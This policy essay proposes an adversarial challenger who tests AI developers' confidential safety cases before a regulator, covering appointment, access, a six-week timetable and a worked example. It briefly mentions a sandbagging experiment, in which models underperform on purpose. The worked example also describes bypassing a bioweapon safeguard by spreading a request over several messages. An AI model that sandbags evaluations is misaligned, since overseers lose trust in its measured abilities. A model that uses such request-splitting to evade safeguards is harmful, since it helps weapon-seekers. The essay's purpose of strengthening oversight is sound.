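Most claims in a safety case are empirical, and a regulator can often repeat a developer's test on the same model or order a harder one. A challenger in AI review could therefore settle by experiment some points that a court advocate can only argue about. In a deportation case, for example, the important events are over, and an advocate can't rerun a meeting that an informant described. But test results may no longer hold once the developer changes the model or the software around it.

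In AI review, the confidential information usually belongs to a company applying for approval. The government in the British control-order cases could drop an allegation to avoid disclosing it, but a developer that withdraws evidence weakens its own application if it has to show that the model is safe. An authority can therefore disregard favourable evidence that it is not allowed to check. A developer might still be happy to leave out unfavourable evidence, so the challenger also needs access to records the developer did not file.

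In AI review, the absent party is the public. A person facing deportation can at least complain about a bad outcome and hire lawyers to contest it, but members of the public will not know that a challenger did poor work unless something goes wrong. The system therefore needs some other way to judge challengers.

### Appointment, selection and pay

FISA judges have gone without an amicus when they thought the answer was obvious, so automatic appointment is the safer rule. It would also be more affordable in AI review than in the FISA Court, since an AI authority would probably receive far fewer applications. But developers change their models constantly, so a sensible rule would require a challenger for the first approval of any model whose safety case relies on confidential evidence about catastrophic harm, and again after a substantial change.

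The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, offers a usable definition of such a change. It covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers train it further, that make a new risk assessment necessary. The bill would also require a verifier to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Such a report could also bring the challenger back. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

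The British record shows the risk of letting one side of a dispute appoint and support its opponent. The House bill comes close to repeating this arrangement. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, but they could choose which one. The government would examine each verifier's independence from the industry before licensing it, but a verifier would still have an incentive to please a very large customer it wanted to keep.

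Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants the whole industry to fund a single standards body with a board of independent technical experts. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Hassabis compared it to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. Pooled funding keeps a reviewer from depending on a single developer for money, although the industry as a whole still pays.

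The developer should pay the authority a fixed fee for the challenger, and a separate body should appoint the person or team, so that an authority embarrassed by one challenger does not pick the next. The challenger's pay should not depend on the decision. One provision in the bill could supply some of the missing incentive. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer fail to act. A similar rule for challengers might be too harsh, since they would then report every conceivable doubt, but the appointing body could review what a challenger missed before reappointing them.

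### Whose interest the challenger represents

The FISA amici disagreed about whether they were advisers or opponents. An AI statute should settle this by making the challenger represent the people the model might harm, and by limiting the argument to whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims.

The second half of that rule matters under the House bill, which treats a risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A challenger who had to argue about benefits would spend much of the time on economics and politics. The developer will argue for the benefits anyway, and the authority can weigh them against the risks.

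The challenger should be required to search for defeaters but not to claim that each one is serious. The challenger could estimate how likely each defeater is to be right, so that officials can tell a grave doubt from a routine one. If a thorough search finds nothing important, the challenger should be able to report that.

### Access to documents and models

If access is a condition of the licence, an AI challenger need not work with the gaps that Amy Jeffress faced, or that an amicus in the Carter Page case would have faced. The challenger should receive earlier approved safety cases, raw test records, and a list of tests the developer ran but did not report.

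The US House of Representatives' bill would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Developers could impose reasonable, narrowly drawn security rules, and a verifier would have to describe any important restriction in its report. A separate part of the bill, on annual compliance audits, would let developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the premises. Requiring work on the premises is reasonable, but a ban on notes would cripple a challenger who has to compare thousands of log entries. It would be better to allow notes and keep them in a secure room under the authority's control. The removal of Rachel Toney's files shows why the developer should not hold the notes.

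The challenger can test the model on the developer's computers without taking a copy away, but must also be able to train it there. Training access was the most useful form of access in the sandbagging experiment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This might help with trade secrets that have little bearing on safety, but a challenger cannot tell what a summary left out.

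### Outside experts, tests and staff

An AI challenger would need outside experts more often than a special advocate does, for instance to ask a virologist whether a particular answer would help someone make a weapon. Canada's experience gives some reason to allow such contact after the challenger has read the file. A challenger should be free to consult other cleared challengers and to ask outsiders general questions. If a question might reveal confidential information, a security officer who works for the authority should decide within two days whether the challenger may ask it, without showing it to the developer.

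The power to run tests is the largest departure from the court models. Each challenger could have a fixed budget of computing time and of the developer's staff time, and could ask the authority to order anything beyond it. A budget lets challengers follow a hunch without justifying it to the people whose work they are challenging, and limits how much time a pointless hunch can waste.

A challenger should be able to question the developer's employees without their managers in the room, because tests alone would not be enough. According to one of the counter-cases in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, no industry with comparable risks relies only on testing the product. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also want evidence about the organisation, such as how it develops the product and handles mistakes.

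### Support, appeal and publication

AI challengers need a small permanent staff, outside both the developer and the authority's licensing branch, to avoid the support problems of the FISA amici and the British special advocates. The staff should keep a searchable archive of past safety cases, defeaters and decisions. An archive is more useful in AI than in the courts because later events can show which objections were right, which would also help in judging the challengers.

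The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing. A challenger team would need most of these skills and probably one lawyer.

The House bill has an imbalance like the one in the FISA Court's rules on appeals. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could then demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to court afterwards. The summary mentions no matching right for anyone to contest a decision to leave a model alone. A modest remedy would let the challenger ask a senior panel within the authority, once and within seven days, to reconsider an approval if the challenger thinks the authority ignored a serious defeater.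 A right to sue would go further, but court cases could delay a release for months.

Publication matters more in AI because the public has no other way to learn that anyone objected. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that a government could use a secret review to favour one company or political party. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says that people can hardly contest a decision whose reasons they cannot see, and cites reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

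The authority should publish a summary of each decision, and the challenger should write the part that explains any dissent. The developer could propose redactions, but the authority should decide on them. Under the House bill, state and federal officials who think a redaction goes too far could ask for a ruling within 30 days. The challenger, who knows what was redacted, should be able to ask as well.

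### A six-week timetable

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 days before filing | The developer gives notice. The appointing body chooses a challenger and checks for conflicts of interest. The challenger lists ways the model could cause harm before seeing the developer's list. |
| 0 | The developer files its safety case and opens its records and the model. |
| 1–20 | The challenger reads the file, requests records, runs tests and interviews staff. The developer has three days to answer each request. |
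| 21 | The challenger sends its defeaters to the authority and the developer at the same time. |
| 28 | The developer replies to each defeater. |
| 35 | The challenger withdraws, narrows or maintains each one. |
| 42 | The authority decides and gives written reasons. |
| 56 | The authority publishes a summary with any dissent. |

Six people working full time for the first three weeks would put in 90 working days, about the same as the four person-months that the DeepMind reviewers needed for one round. Sending the defeaters to the developer and the authority at the same time follows a rule for verifiers in the House bill, and it prevents the developer from asking for changes before the authority has seen the original. The bill would give a developer 14 days to answer a verifier's report, and the verifier seven days to assess the answer. One week is tight for the developer's reply, but the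 developer has far more staff than the challenger.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new chatbot to anyone with a free account. The model could help someone build a biological weapon, so the safety case relies on a safeguard that blocks dangerous answers. The developer reports that the safeguard did not fail in any of 1,000 trials.

The challenger can object to this figure before opening any confidential file. If the trials are independent, a safeguard that fails in 0.3% of attempts has a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. At the 95% confidence level, the trials therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Someone who made 100 independent attempts against a safeguard with that failure rate would have about a 26% chance of getting through at least once. To rule out rates above 0.01% at the same confidence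 level, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The logs make the evidence look weaker. The developer used only 50 different prompts and ran each one 20 times. If the safeguard nearly always treats the same prompt in the same way, the evidence is closer to 50 trials than to 1,000. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The logs also list 40 runs that the developer left out of its report.

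The challenger then tries a method the developer did not, spreading a dangerous request over several innocent-looking messages. The safeguard fails in nine of 600 attempts, or 1.5%. Allowing for chance, the true failure rate for this method is probably between 0.7% and 2.8%. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures, because the challenger chose a method that seemed likely to work, but someone building a weapon would also choose such a method.

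On day 21 the challenger files three defeaters:

- The trials cover too few prompts to support the claimed failure rate.
- The safeguard fails when a user spreads a request over several messages.
- The 40 missing runs may include failures.

The developer concedes the point about prompts and withdraws its original figure. It shows that the 40 runs crashed before the model produced an answer. It changes the safeguard to read whole conversations and reports no failures in 3,000 new trials with multi-message requests. It also argues that its monitoring of suspicious accounts would have caught most of the nine successful attempts.

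The challenger checks the crash records and withdraws the objection about missing runs. But the 3,000 new trials closely resemble the attacks that the developer had just used to improve the safeguard. The safeguard still fails twice on 400 fresh variations. The challenger maintains a narrower version of the defeater and adds that no independent party has tested the account monitoring.

On day 42 the authority allows the developer to offer the model to research institutions whose identity it has checked. It does not allow free accounts until an outside evaluator has tested the monitoring. The challenger would have delayed both releases, because an attacker could steal a researcher's password. The public summary, published two weeks later, gives the original and corrected test figures, the conditions of the approval and the challenger's dissent. It omits how to get past the safeguard by spreading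 a request over several messages.

A good auditor could have found the repeated prompts, and perhaps the multi-message attack. The procedure adds requirements that the developer answer each objection by a deadline and that the authority explain what it made of the answer.

### Leaks and delay

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Deeks acknowledges this risk, although as of 2020 the companies, local governments and allies in that study had not been behind any high-profile leaks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers on strict terms. This practice is reassuring about commercial secrets, but less so about a working method for getting past a safeguard, which could do harm within hours if leaked. Only the one or two team members who need such details should see them, and the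 developer should be able to fix the weakness before the authority publishes anything about it. A leaked training method can't be made secret again, so the challenger should have to show why a safety claim depends on such a method before reading about it.

Delay is the harder objection. The June 2026 executive order on AI gives the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, and industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. A six-week review would exceed the 30-day limit by 12 days. To fit within it, the authority would have to drop the second round of argument or get the records earlier, while the developer was still finishing the model. In 14 days, a challenger could do little more than write one critique.

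The delay should be compared with those developers already face. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, and did not learn until 8 July that it could release the model widely. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export-control order, and a review process with no published criteria or fixed timetable. Some developers might prefer a longer wait with a known end to a shorter one that depends on an official's discretion. But six weeks is a long time in this industry, and the delay would hurt users as well as companies.

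To limit the damage, the authority should go ahead without any material the challenger submits late, and stop the clock when the developer is late. Urgent security fixes should go out immediately, with any challenge afterwards.

### Scarce experts and conflicts of interest

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that the best independent testing comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, in Tech Policy Press, raises the concern that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies that make them.

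However, the number of people needed is modest. If an authority received 12 applications a year and each one occupied six people for six weeks, it would need nine or ten full-time challengers. Some could come from outside AI, since the best objection to DeepMind's safety case drew on accidents in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations could form consortia or hire subcontractors to cover gaps in their expertise, and challengers could do the same. Ten good people would still be a noticeable loss to the groups that now test models, so a country with very few experts might do better to put them all into testing.

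Strict rules on conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. Banning everyone who has ever worked at an AI company, for example, would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. For past jobs and friendships, disclosure and a waiting period are probably enough. But people who own shares in the developer or a competitor, or are negotiating for a job with either, should not serve. Developers should be able to object to a challenger on stated grounds, such as a public campaign against the company, but the appointing body should make the final decision.

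No rule will remove the suspicion that a challenger's presence makes a weak review look sound. Challengers should at least be free to resign publicly and to report that they lacked the time or access to do the job.

### Where designers could reasonably choose differently

Someone who cares most about detailed knowledge of a company might prefer permanent examiners. ARI, an AI policy group, describes a team that stays with one developer for years. Such a team would notice if a test went from taking six weeks to taking two, and would ask why. A challenger who arrives with each application could easily miss that. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. An authority with enough money could have both and let the challenger use the examiners' records. With less money, it should probably start with the examiners, since their work is useful even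 when there is no application to contest.

The timing of the review is also an open choice. Designers who care most about speed could approve models first and audit a random selection afterwards. This is reasonable for a model that the developer can switch off, but much less so for one whose weights the developer intends to publish, because nobody can recall the copies.

There is also a case for letting the challenger publish a dissent but not ask for reconsideration. A published dissent may influence an authority that cares about its reputation, and it cannot delay a release. This could be enough for designers who trust the authority. Those who expect the industry to capture the authority would want to keep at least the right to ask for reconsideration, and perhaps add a rule that the authority cannot approve a model while a defeater it accepts as serious remains unanswered.
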